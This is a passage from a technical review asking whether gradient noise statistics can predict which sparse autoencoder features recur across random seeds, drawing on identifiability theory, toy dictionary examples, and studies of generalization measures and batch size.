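*On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026), which uses the GSNR to analyse networks that learn to choose training data, calls this line of research relatively underexplored. The paper lists further uses in knowledge distillation, where one network learns to imitate another, and in automated search for network designs. *Federated Learning for Feature Generalization with Convex Constraints* (2026) draws on the one-step ratio for networks that many devices train together.

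### Extending the view to dictionaries

None of these methods concerns SAEs, so applying the view to dictionaries is an extension. The argument would be that if a pattern is common in the activations, the tokens on which a feature fires will produce gradients that pull its decoder column toward a similar direction. The column should then end up in the same place from many different starting points, so an SAE trained with another seed should find the feature again. If the gradients pull in different directions, the column's final direction should depend more on where it started.

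The closest evidence comes from the order in which networks learn examples. Earlier work found that image classifiers with different random starts get many of the same examples right after a single pass through the data. Chatterjee and Zielinski collected photographs that ResNet-50 reliably learns early or reliably learns late. Gradients agreed much more within the early group than within the late group. When they trained the network on one photograph at a time, it learned the early ones no faster, so the advantage came from what those photographs had in common. Consistent gradients thus accompanied a result that recurred across random starts, but that result concerned which examples the networks learned first, not which features they formed.

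In the two-neuron model, consistent gradients reduced the influence of the starting weights but did not eliminate it. The output weight of the neuron with the shared input overtook the memorizing neuron's output weight even when the memorizing neuron's started 10 or 20 times larger, but not when the head start was big enough.

Chatterjee and Zielinski's theoretical bound does not cover cross-seed stability. It limits how much a trained network changes when a researcher swaps one training example for another, whereas cross-seed stability concerns a change in the starting weights.

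The two-neuron model also affects which weights a researcher should measure. A decoder column is a set of output weights, so its gradients could be consistent even if the encoder has learned a poor rule for when the feature fires. A thorough test would also compute a GSNR for the feature's encoder weights. On a token where a ReLU feature is active, the gradient of these weights is −2(dᵢ · e)x, where e is again the residual x − x̂.

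### The single-pass objection

Liu and colleagues explain a gap between performance on training data and on new data, but most SAEs have hardly any such gap. Training usually uses each activation vector only once, so the weights cannot depend on upcoming tokens, and the non-overfitting assumption holds almost perfectly. The formula should therefore be more accurate for an SAE than for a classifier that passes over the same images thousands of times, but its values hardly differ between features.

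Suppose an SAE trains on 500 million tokens and one of its features has a GSNR of 0.0009, which is about the value for a feature that fires on nine tokens in 10,000 with an identical gradient each time. Then nr is 450,000 and R is 1 − 1/450,001, or about 0.999998. If the GSNR were a hundred times lower, R would still be 0.9998. R would fall to 0.5 only if the GSNR were two in a billion, which is the value for a feature that fires on a single token in the whole run.

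Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features respond mostly to rare surface forms of the text. But even a feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens fires 5,000 times in this run, which is enough to bring R very close to 1 if its gradients are reasonably consistent. R would then be nearly the same for a feature that every seed finds as for one that only one seed finds.

Chatterjee and Zielinski allow for this case in their theory, noting that a model can generalize well despite inconsistent gradients because it has many training examples. The evidence from random labels is also less relevant in the single-pass setting. In those experiments a low GSNR was a sign of memorization, but an SAE trained on each token once has little opportunity to memorize, so any instability in its features probably has another cause.

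### The reply from learning speed

The GSNR may still track how fast a feature is learned, even if it predicts little about generalization. *Coherent Gradients* (2020) gives the basic reason. When the gradients of m examples are equally long, the squared length of their sum is m times that of one gradient if they are perpendicular, and m² times if they are identical. The loss therefore falls faster when the examples' gradients align.

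For speed, the relevant number of examples is the batch size B, not the size of the dataset. McCandlish and colleagues estimate that a training step at the best learning rate makes

1 / (1 + noise scale/B)

of the progress that it would make without noise. For one parameter the noise scale is 1/r, so this fraction becomes Br/(Br + 1). It is the formula of Liu and colleagues with the batch size in place of the dataset size. An SAE batch contains thousands of tokens instead of hundreds of millions, so differences in GSNR matter again.

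The reply is stronger for Adam, the usual optimizer. Adam divides by √v, which cancels the overall size of the gradients. Cho and colleagues derive the remaining factor as √(Br/(Br + 1)) for a batch of B examples. A parameter with a low GSNR, r, therefore takes smaller average steps even if its gradients are large. The table applies all three formulas to single features, with batches of 4,096 tokens.

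| GSNR | R over 500 million tokens | Progress per step, relative to no noise | Average Adam step, relative to no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0009 | 0.999998 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 0.00009 | 0.99998 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 0.000009 | 0.9998 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

R is almost constant over this range, while the average Adam step shrinks to about a fifth of its noise-free size. These figures are rough, because McCandlish and colleagues derived their formula for whole networks and because Adam's averages are erratic for features that rarely fire. A feature's GSNR also depends strongly on how often it fires, so frequency alone could explain much of the difference in speed.

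The reply also depends on slow features being unstable because training ends before they settle. If that is true, longer training should make more features reappear. Lim and colleagues found this in some of their SAEs. With 64 active features per token, the stable share followed an S-shaped curve and reached about 64% after a billion tokens, and with 128 it reached about 56%. With 256, it stayed near zero throughout. Slow learning could explain the first two curves, but it explains the third only if those SAEs needed far more than a billion tokens.

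### How an SAE feature's GSNR should change during training

The learning-speed reply would be easier to test if researchers knew when a feature's GSNR should be high. Liu and colleagues saw GSNR rise early in training in deep networks but fall throughout training in shallow models. An SAE has a single hidden layer, so it is between the two in depth.

In one of their smaller experiments, the GSNR seems to have risen because the first layer was learning useful features, and a single hidden layer was enough for this to happen. They trained a network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons to predict the product of the inputs from 200 examples. When both layers could learn, the second layer's average GSNR rose markedly. When they froze the first layer, the GSNR fell at the start and stayed low. They also followed five hidden neurons in the network where both layers could learn. At the start, none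 had a correlation with the target stronger than 0.33. By the time the GSNR of their output weights peaked, four of the five had correlations between 0.40 and 0.53.

An SAE has the same arrangement. The encoder learns when a feature fires while the decoder learns its direction, and each can improve the other's gradients. As the encoder gets better at picking out tokens with a common pattern, the gradients from those tokens become more consistent about the direction of the decoder column. The encoder's gradients in turn distinguish the tokens that contain the pattern more clearly as the column turns towards it.

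Chatterjee and Zielinski show a similar feedback effect in a toy problem with four examples. In their linear model, each example helps 2.5 examples throughout training. When they replace each weight with a product of two weights, the count rises during training from 2.5 to nearly 4, the maximum.

An SAE feature's GSNR should therefore rise while the feature forms and fall as the decoder converges. Chatterjee and Zielinski saw this pattern in most of the networks they measured, on random data as well as real data, so the shape of the curve alone would not show that a feature is real.

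Since features may form at different times, a researcher could record the height and timing of each feature's peak instead of measuring all features at the same step. If the learning-speed account is right, features that peak early should reappear most often under other seeds. The measurements would have to start early, especially in SAEs whose encoder and decoder begin with matching weights. The two are then partly aligned before training, so the rise to the peak may be short.

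## The view that gradient noise cannot tell one valid dictionary from another

The argument from consistent gradients assumes that the data push each decoder column towards one particular direction, but on the opposing view they often do not. Several different dictionaries may reconstruct the activations equally well, and the starting weights then determine which one a run learns. Per-example gradients measure how similar the next update to one set of weights would be across training examples, but they carry no information about another set that fits the same examples equally well.

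On this view, instability is a failure of identifiability, meaning that the data and the training objective do not determine a single dictionary, even when the order of its features is ignored. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, advises researchers to present SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition" rather than as the true features.

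### How much two seeds share

The main evidence comes from Paulo and Belrose, whose two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. In a smaller case that they studied in more detail, two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on one layer of Pythia 160M for 8 billion tokens, shared 42%. The cosine similarities of the paired features fell into two groups, one of close counterparts and one of largely unrelated features, so most of the features that were not shared had no similar counterpart in the other SAE.

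If every run drew its features from one large common pool, training with more seeds should eventually produce a match for each feature. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training seven more SAEs. With nine in total, about 35% of features still appeared in only one. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline in this share better than one that falls to zero, though nine runs are few for such an extrapolation.

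Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model using its description could tell active from inactive passages with 86.5% accuracy. Its cosine similarity with the feature paired with it in the other SAE was only 0.10. A single run evidently misses many interpretable features, although features found by more seeds had better descriptions on average.

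The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or allowed more of them to be active at once, and it rose with longer training. The effect of training time supports the learning-speed account, in which features are unstable partly because they haven't finished training. The effect of dictionary size is harder to interpret, because a larger dictionary leaves more room for alternatives but probably also holds more rare features, which take longer to learn.

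The SAE's design mattered too. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which decide separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, also shared more than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the many local optima of the SAE loss. They suggest that TopK makes it worse because its output jumps when one latent displaces another among the k largest. They mentioned only the local optima in the first version of their paper, and they did not test the explanation in either version.

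Local optima can differ in loss, in which case a researcher could simply keep the best run. An exact tie leaves no such option.

### Two dictionaries that both fit perfectly

A small example shows that exact ties are possible. Let all the activation vectors lie in a plane at angles between 26.6° and 63.4°, which are the directions of (2, 1) and (1, 2). Consider two dictionaries with two unit-length columns each:

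- Dictionary A has columns at −30° and 70°.
- Dictionary B has columns at 20° and 120°.

The data lie between the two columns in both dictionaries, so every data point is a sum of positive multiples of both. If the columns are at angles α and β, a data point of length r at angle θ has the activations

z₁ = r sin(β − θ) / sin(β − α)

z₂ = r sin(θ − α) / sin(β − α)

Both are linear functions of the data point, so a ReLU encoder or a TopK encoder with k = 2 can compute them exactly. The point (1, 1) has activations of 0.61 and 1.39 in dictionary A and 1.39 and 0.61 in dictionary B, and both dictionaries reconstruct it perfectly.

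The residual x − x̂ is therefore zero for every data point. The gradients of the decoder column and of the encoder weights both contain the residual as a factor, so every per-example gradient is zero in both dictionaries. The GSNR and the noise scale become 0/0. No other gradient statistic could distinguish the dictionaries, because the two sets of gradients are identical.

The dictionaries are nevertheless different. The column at −30° has cosines of 0.64 and −0.87 with the columns of B, and the column at 70° has a cosine of 0.64 with both. The best match is 0.64, below the usual threshold of 0.7, so A and B share no features. (A researcher who ignored the sign would count −0.87 as a match, although those two columns point in nearly opposite directions.)

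Infinitely many dictionaries between A and B also fit perfectly. Any pair of columns less than 180° apart does so if one is at 26.6° or below and the other at 63.4° or above. Turning both columns of A by 50° produces B, and the loss can stay at zero throughout. Training stops at the first of these solutions it reaches, and which one that is depends on the starting weights. A and B still span the same plane, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that groups of unstable features in real SAEs can likewise span similar subspaces under different seeds.

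The example proves that gradient statistics can fail, but not that they usually do. It has no noise and no more features than dimensions. It also has no sparsity, since both features are active on every data point.

### How an L1 penalty breaks the tie

Dictionaries that fit equally well can differ in the sum of their activations, which an L1 penalty keeps low. If m is the angle halfway between the columns and w is the angle separating them, the formulas above give

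z₁ + z₂ = r cos(m − θ) / cos(w/2)

The table shows this sum for three data points, with a third dictionary whose columns lie exactly at the edges of the data.

| Data point | Dictionary A | Dictionary B | Columns at 26.6° and 63.4° |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3.46 | 2.53 | 2.24 |
| (1, 1) | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.49 |
| (1, 2) | 2.53 | 3.46 | 2.24 |
| Average | 2.66 | 2.66 | 1.99 |

A and B are mirror images, so their averages are equal, but the third dictionary has a lower sum for every point. The reason applies whenever one pair of columns lies inside a wider pair. Each inner column is a sum of positive multiples of the outer two. All the columns have length one, so by the triangle inequality those multiples add up to at least one. Describing a data point with the outer columns therefore takes at least as much total activation as describing it with the inner ones.

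Among dictionaries that fit perfectly, the L1 penalty thus favours the narrowest cone that contains the data, and here only one dictionary has that cone. If the penalty is small, the trained dictionary should end up close to that one. *BLISS* (2026) describes a related result for dictionaries with no more columns than dimensions. Under suitable conditions, minimizing a volume identifies the true dictionary.

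This fits the finding that L1-trained SAEs are more stable than TopK SAEs, but it doesn't establish the cause. Real SAEs have many more features than dimensions, so there may be more than one narrowest cone. The jumps in TopK's output could also explain the difference in stability.

The finding is also in dispute. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, this time on the image model DINOv2. After one-to-one matching, the average cosine between seeds was 0.71 for the L1 SAEs and 0.54 for TopK. But *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reached an average of 0.80 with TopK SAEs on language-model activations. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) compares the two sets of results and notes that TopK was more consistent than the L1 design in the settings *Position* used.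 Different numbers of dead latents may explain part of the conflict.

The rest of the training recipe seems to matter at least as much. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) also trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2, but measured an average of 0.84, compared with 0.54 for Fel and colleagues. Nelson and colleagues used a dictionary about twice as large and a measure that ignored the sign of the cosine.

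### Gradients at a stationary point

Real SAEs never reconstruct perfectly, so their per-example gradients are not all zero. The difficulty remains if training reaches a stationary point, where the mean gradient is zero.

If each data point in the example also has a third coordinate, set at random to +0.1 or −0.1, A and B are still optimal. Two columns cannot capture both the plane and this coordinate, and the plane contains more of the variation. The residual is now (0, 0, ±0.1), and the gradient on a column has size 0.2 times its activation and points up or down at random. The individual gradients are nonzero but average to zero, so the GSNR of every column is zero and the noise scale is infinite.

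The same holds for any feature at such a point, whether every seed finds it or only one does. Estimates from a sample would be slightly above zero because of sampling noise, so ranking the features by these estimates would give a random order.

Penalties on the encoder complicate this slightly. At a stationary point of the full loss, the reconstruction gradient of the encoder weights cancels the penalty gradient, so it need not be zero. Its gradient signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR) therefore depends on the penalty strength the researcher chose.

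### Reading the statistic along the training path

Supporters of gradient statistics can reply that researchers could measure them during training rather than at the end. While a feature is forming, its mean gradient is large, and each example's gradient for its dictionary column might show whether other runs would learn the same feature.

We can test this reply with the two dictionaries. Suppose training starts from the columns of A, but the encoder's activations are half the correct size. The residual on each data point x is then x/2, and every point pulls both columns inwards. For the three data points in the table, the GSNR is 1.9 for each column, far higher than is typical in real networks. It is also 1.9 for each column when training starts from B. If the encoder's activations reach the correct size quickly, the residual vanishes before the columns have moved far, and the two runs stop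 at different dictionaries.

Now add a small L1 penalty and let the encoder adjust to it fully. The penalty lowers the activations and leaves a residual that is the same on every data point:

x − x̂ = λ(d₁ + d₂) / (2(1 + d₁ · d₂))

This residual pulls each column towards the other. Only the activation varies between examples, so a column's GSNR is the squared mean of its activation divided by its variance. In dictionary A this is about 2.2 for the column at −30° and 26 for the column at 70°, and dictionary B has the same two values. This time the columns keep turning until both runs approach the narrowest cone, so the final features are stable.

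Gradients were consistent in both cases, but the consistency lasted long enough for the runs to converge in only one. A single high consistency reading is therefore poor evidence of stability. Measurements taken throughout training might be better evidence, but they would still describe only one run, and the researcher would have to infer that runs from other starting points reach the same dictionary.

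### What uniqueness theorems require

The reply is more promising if sparse data usually have only one good dictionary, because differences between seeds would then come from incomplete training. Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which a sparse dictionary is unique.

Sparsity can remove the kind of tie in the example. If only one feature is active at a time, each data point lies along a column, so the columns' directions are visible in the data. If two features are active at a time in three dimensions, points that use features 1 and 2 fill part of one plane, and points that use features 1 and 3 fill part of another. The planes meet in a line along the direction of feature 1. So when features occur in varied combinations, the data determine their directions. In the example, the two features always occurred together, so the data could not determine the direction of either one.

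Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove a formal version of this in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* Suppose the data come from a dictionary of m columns with at most k active at once, where k is less than m, and no two different sets of k-sparse activations produce the same vector (the spark condition). If the data include enough examples of every combination of k columns, then any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the data exactly with k active columns must match the original, up to the order and scaling of its columns. The proof uses a counting argument to show that, given enough examples of one combination, some combination in the second dictionary must account for at least k of them, which forces the two combinations to span the same subspace.

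One version of the theorem requires k + 1 random examples of every possible combination of k active features. For 4,096 features with 20 active, that is about 10⁵⁵ examples, far more than any real dataset contains. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller datasets may also determine a dictionary, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

The spark condition alone does not guarantee a unique dictionary. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reports that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error satisfies the condition, and concludes that its features are therefore unique. But dictionaries A and B both satisfy the condition and reconstruct perfectly, yet they differ. The condition makes the activations unique for a given dictionary. For the dictionary itself to be unique, the data must also contain varied combinations of active features.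 Checking the condition is NP-hard, and no known method does it efficiently for large dictionaries.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, allow for noise and for a dictionary of the wrong size. Under their conditions, the error in the recovered columns grows in proportion to the noise, and not every combination of features has to appear. If the true dictionary has m columns and the learned one has m′, the theorem guarantees the recovery of at least

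m − (r − 1)(m′ − m)

true columns, where r is the number of required combinations that contain each feature. With 1,000 true features, r = 2 and 100 surplus columns, it guarantees 900. With r = 20, only 50 surplus columns reduce the guarantee to 50. Nobody knows the true number of features in a language model, if there is one, so an SAE's width could easily fall outside the range the theorem covers.

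Nelson and colleagues prove a version for SAEs. Two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and activations if four conditions hold:

- Both have a low reconstruction error on almost all the data.
- Columns that are active on the same example, or on two randomly chosen examples, are close enough to perpendicular.
- The features occur in varied combinations, and no two always occur together.
- The activations within each combination vary enough.

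The differences between the SAEs shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. Researchers can estimate the second condition from a sample of activations, so it is more practical than the spark condition.

Experiments on artificial data with 4,096 known features agreed with the theorem. The best design allowed negative activations, penalized overlap between columns and refined its activations over five steps. It had a reconstruction error of 0.001 and an average cosine similarity of 0.999 between runs with different seeds. An ordinary TopK SAE had an error of 0.447 and a cosine similarity of 0.61.

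On Pythia 160M, the same design again had the lowest error (0.148, against 0.166 for TopK), but its average cosine was slightly lower (0.80 against 0.81). Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimization is the remaining obstacle for this design. If they are right, the path training takes matters, and gradient statistics might help. But an error of 0.148 is far from the limit where the theorem guarantees agreement, so ties between dictionaries remain possible.

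They also prove that a stable dictionary does not ensure stable activations. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well and still activate different features on the same input. Measurements of two TopK SAEs on Pythia are consistent with this. Their average column cosine was 0.81, but only 40% of the features active in either SAE on a given token were active in both. Even if a statistic predicted that a decoder column would reappear, it would not necessarily predict when that feature fires.

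### Raising stability by constraining the weights

If more than one dictionary fits the data, an extra condition on the weights can narrow the choice. Jedryszek and Crook added an L2 penalty, which penalizes the squared size of the weights, to TopK SAEs on the language model Pythia 70M. Under the strict matching rule, the share of live features that recurred across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. The mean maximum cosine similarity among live features rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7.

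Much of this gain came from a smaller dictionary. In the setting with 40 active features per token, only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents survived, so a 35% share is about 600 features, while 2% of the full dictionary would be about 330. The number of shared features therefore grew much less than the share did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they did not train one.

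The surviving features did have more predictable effects. When Jedryszek and Crook added a feature's direction to the model's activations during text generation, the output moved towards the described concept in 13.0% of trials for the penalized SAE and 6.3% for the SAE without the penalty. This comparison leaves out 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalized SAE because they had no valid description.

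In the two-dimensional example, an L2 penalty would narrow the choice of dictionary, but not to a single one. The decoder columns have fixed length, so the penalty affects only the encoder, whose squared weights add up to 2/sin²w. This sum is lowest when the columns are perpendicular, but many perpendicular pairs contain the data.

*Aligned Training* replaces the penalty with a fixed rule that the inner product of each feature's encoder weights and decoder column must equal one. This keeps the direction that detects a feature from drifting too far from the direction the feature writes. In standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, the rule reduced dead features from about 20% to almost none and improved reconstruction. It also made TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents on the language model Gemma 2 2B more similar across seeds, and the difference appeared early in training.

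The inner product is informative in ordinary SAEs too. Across the features of one such SAE, it correlated at 0.65 with each feature's similarity to its best match in a larger SAE, and at 0.32 with the feature's auto-interpretability score. Computing it requires only the finished weights, not gradients or a second run.

Even so, the rule would not choose between dictionaries A and B. A perfect encoder for either one is the inverse of its decoder matrix, so the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder vectors is already one. *Aligned Training* prevents the encoder and decoder from turning separately, but a whole dictionary can still turn while fitting the data.

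### The dispute over archetypal SAEs

Fel and colleagues restrict the decoder instead. In their archetypal SAE, every decoder column must be a weighted average of data points, or in practice of k-means cluster centres. A relaxed version lets columns move a short distance from these averages. On DINOv2, the relaxed version had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 between runs, compared with 0.54 for TopK, and explained almost the same share of the variance.

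Brzozowski and Chung trace this stability to the starting weights. In every run, the decoder began as an exact copy of the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training. To separate the effect of this shared start from that of the restriction, they removed the restriction, leaving an ordinary TopK SAE that starts from the cluster centres. The table shows one minus the average cosine between runs, so lower values mean more similar dictionaries.

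| SAE | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia 160M: distance | Pythia 160M: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The dictionaries were most similar with the shared start and no archetypal restriction, and the restriction made reconstruction worse. The test covered only images of rabbits and one layer of one language model, with the original settings. It did not address other results of Fel and colleagues, including a benchmark in which archetypal SAEs recovered known objects from image collages with 95% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK.

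Brzozowski and Chung also found a measurement problem. If the activations have a large common average, all cluster centres point in roughly the same direction and appear similar whatever they represent. Subtracting the average reduced the mean cosine between two centres from 0.36 on Pythia and 0.30 on DINOv2 to close to zero.

Researchers studying gradient statistics could make the same mistake with the starting weights. The Google DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that its public Gemma Scope SAEs all started from the same random seed. Two of these SAEs may therefore have similar features because of their shared start, and no gradient statistic could be expected to predict that similarity.

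Brzozowski and Chung tracked the distance between two runs throughout training to see whether the runs converged or had simply started out similar. This time they matched each column to its nearest counterpart in the other run. Archetypal SAEs with random starting weights began about 0.88 apart and were still 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs also started far apart, but their distance fell steadily to 0.17.

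This is some of the best support for reading gradients along the training path, because both TopK runs used the same data and their updates brought unrelated dictionaries closer together. But the distance is an average over all features, so it does not show whether the features that converged were the ones with the most consistent gradients.

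## How well gradient noise has predicted generalization and batch size

Researchers originally studied gradient noise to predict generalization and choose a batch size, and they have tested both uses extensively on whole networks. The results are mixed in each case and depend heavily on how and when they measured the noise.

### Ranking 2,187 image classifiers

The first large comparison was *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019). This group, which is different from the one that built the GSNR into optimizers, trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven hyperparameters with three settings each. They stopped training each network when its loss reached about 0.01. By then almost all the networks classified more than 99% of the training images correctly, but their generalization gaps still varied widely. The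 group then tested how well about 40 measures, computed without test data, could rank the networks by the size of this gap.

The score was Kendall's rank correlation, the share of network pairs that a measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. Suppose three networks have gradient noise of 1, 2 and 3 and generalization gaps of 5, 9 and 7 percentage points. The noise ranks two of the three pairs correctly, so the correlation is 2/3 − 1/3, or 0.33. A perfect measure scores 1 and guessing scores 0.

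A single correlation over all the networks can mislead. Deeper networks in this collection had smaller generalization gaps, so anything that changes with depth would seem to predict generalization. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a measure that identifies a network's depth perfectly but is otherwise random, which would score 0.362 over the whole collection. They therefore also compare networks in groups of three that differ in only one hyperparameter. They average the correlations over all the groups for each hyperparameter, and then over the seven hyperparameters. The depth measure is informative only in the groups where depth varies, so its score falls to 0.11.

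This protection is only partial because, in a group where only the learning rate varies, the learning rate might change both the gradient noise and the gap, even if neither affects the other.

Jiang and colleagues measured gradient noise as the variance of the gradients, once after the first pass through the data and again at the end of training. Unlike the GSNR and the noise scale, this measure doesn't compare the noise to the mean gradient. The table shows the rank correlations, with the best measure in the study, a form of sharpness, for comparison. Sharpness is how easily small changes to the weights damage the network's performance on its training data.

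| Hyperparameter varied | Gradient variance after one pass | Final gradient variance | Best sharpness measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.071 | 0.452 | 0.570 |
| Dropout | 0.378 | 0.119 | 0.148 |
| Learning rate | 0.376 | 0.427 | 0.762 |
| Depth | −0.517 | 0.141 | 0.824 |
| Optimizer | 0.121 | 0.245 | 0.297 |
| Weight decay | 0.221 | 0.432 | 0.741 |
| Width | 0.037 | 0.230 | 0.269 |
| Average | 0.098 | 0.292 | 0.516 |

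Networks with noisier final gradients tended to have larger generalization gaps whichever hyperparameter varied, as expected if consistent gradients mark real patterns. But the relationship is loose. Gradient variance's average score of 0.292 corresponds to ordering about 65% of pairs correctly, compared with 76% for the sharpness measure. The path norm, which measures the size of the weights without using training gradients, scored slightly higher, at 0.311.

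Jiang and colleagues also tested how much each measure reveals about which of two networks has the larger generalization gap when some of their hyperparameters are already known. On a scale from 0 to 1, final gradient variance scored 0.033, early variance 0.001 and the best sharpness measure 0.054 in the least favourable case with up to two known hyperparameters. These scores are all low, but the measures rank in the same order. Repeating the experiment five times, and once on photographs of house numbers, gave similar results.

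The weak early score fits poorly with the GSNR theory. The theory's assumptions hold best early in training, so early gradients should predict generalization better than later ones.

Depth explains part of the discrepancy. Deeper networks had smaller gaps, but the score of −0.517 implies that they mostly had noisier early gradients. Without depth, the early average rises to 0.20 and the final one to 0.32, which removes about 40% of the difference. The theory also concerns the GSNR, not the variance alone, and covers only a single step, whereas nearly all of the run comes after the first pass through the data.

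This pattern still makes gradient noise harder to use on SAEs. Researchers would have to measure a feature's GSNR before the dictionary converges, and in these classifiers early measurements were less informative than later ones.

### A retest on corrupted images

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, retested many of the same measures and added new ones. They trained about 13,000 small image classifiers of three designs on CIFAR-10 and computed the measures from the original training data. They then tested whether each measure predicted the gap between accuracy on the training images and on altered test images. Some of the test images were corrupted, for example with random noise, and others came from sequences of small perturbations.

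Their results for ordinary test images do not reproduce the earlier finding. The average rank correlation between final gradient variance and the gap was −0.01, compared with 0.292 in the earlier study. It was higher for the altered images, at 0.18 for corruptions and 0.24 for perturbations.

The correlation changed most when only weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, varied. On ordinary images, it was 0.432 in the earlier study and −0.23 in the new one. The different stopping rules may explain this. Jiang and colleagues trained every network to the same loss, because networks trained for a fixed time fit their data to different degrees, and the training loss alone then predicts generalization. Nakai and colleagues trained every network for 100 passes through the data. Stronger weight decay probably left the training loss higher, which makes gradients larger and more variable,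 while also narrowing the generalization gap. This fits their finding that the training loss had a correlation of −0.32 with the gap when only weight decay varied.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) had warned of this kind of problem. According to Nakai and colleagues, it showed that a measure's apparent reliability can depend strongly on the experimental conditions. An average correlation hides such failures, so Nakai and colleagues also calculate sign errors. They take two settings that differ in one hyperparameter, compare repeated runs of each, and record how often the measure and the generalization gap rank the runs in opposite orders. A sign error of 0 means the orders always match, 0.5 is chance, and anything higher means the measure is misleading.

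The spread of sign errors matters as much as the average. A measure with an error of 0.1 in half of the comparisons and 0.7 in the other half averages 0.4, which is better than chance, but it would mislead a researcher whose comparison was in the second half. In one of the three network designs, many measures did no better than chance when the learning rate varied, while more of them were reliable when weight decay varied.

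Nakai and colleagues use regret to assess how well each measure works for choosing a network. They use each measure to pick one run from a set, and the regret is the distance from the best gap in the set to that run's gap, as a fraction of the distance from the best gap to the worst. If the gaps range from 10 to 30 percentage points and the chosen run has a gap of 15, the regret is (15 − 10)/(30 − 10), or 0.25. The main analysis covers 26 sets and includes only runs with a training loss of at most 0.01. The table shows the average regret with and without this cutoff for both kinds of altered images.

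| How the run is chosen | Regret with cutoff | Regret without cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Best sharpness measure | 0.132 | 0.071 |
| Lowest final gradient variance | 0.160 | 0.274 |
| Highest accuracy on held-out ordinary images | 0.178 | 0.300 |
| Average of five gradient-based measures | 0.221 | 0.239 |
| Lowest gradient noise scale | 0.465 | 0.223 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.478 |

With the cutoff, choosing by the noise scale was no better than choosing at random. Its regret was higher than the random score, but the 95% interval (0.356 to 0.571) includes that score. Final gradient variance did much better and came close to the best sharpness measure. The average for the five gradient-based measures hides this difference, since the four other than the noise scale average 0.16.

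The formula may partly explain the poor result. Nakai and colleagues divide the variance by the squared mean for each parameter and then average the ratios, whereas the usual noise scale sums the variances and the squared means across parameters before dividing. If two parameters both have a variance of 1 and their mean gradients are 1 and 0.01, their ratios are 1 and 10,000. The average is about 5,000, nearly all of it from the parameter with almost no signal, while the usual noise scale is 2/1.0001, or about 2. The poor result is therefore evidence mainly against averaging the ratios. It is also a reason to compute an SAE feature's GSNR by dividing sums over its decoder column instead of averaging ratios.

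Without the cutoff, the noise scale did far better than random choice and slightly better than final gradient variance. However, the larger pool includes networks that had not finished fitting their training data. These networks still have a large mean gradient, which lowers their noise scale, and low training accuracy, which keeps their gap small. Choosing by noise scale may therefore have favored unfinished networks over good ones. Nakai and colleagues caution that a run with a small gap can have low accuracy on both the training images and the altered ones. A comparison between SAEs trained to different stages could mislead in the same way.

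All of this evidence comes from small convolutional image classifiers and artificial changes to images. Nakai and colleagues do not extend their rankings to larger datasets, to natural changes in the data, or to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They also did not specify the loss cutoff in advance, and many of the 26 sets share architectures and runs, so the intervals understate the uncertainty.

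### The noise scale as a guide to batch size

Predicting generalization was never the main purpose of the noise scale, which McCandlish and colleagues introduced as a guide to batch size. Their argument starts with the expected change in loss after one step of size ε against the gradient of a batch of B examples:

−ε|G|² + ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

Here G is the true gradient and Σ the covariance of the per-example gradients, as before. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, which gradient noise increases. At the best step size, this gives the fraction of noise-free progress that the learning-speed argument used, 1/(1 + N/B), where

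N = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG)

If the loss curves equally in all directions, H is a multiple of the identity matrix and cancels out. N then equals the simple noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|².

The formula implies a trade-off between training steps and training examples. If N stays constant and a run without noise would need S steps, a run with batch size B needs S(1 + N/B) steps and S(B + N) examples. The table shows the result for N = 1,000 and S = 10,000.

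| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |

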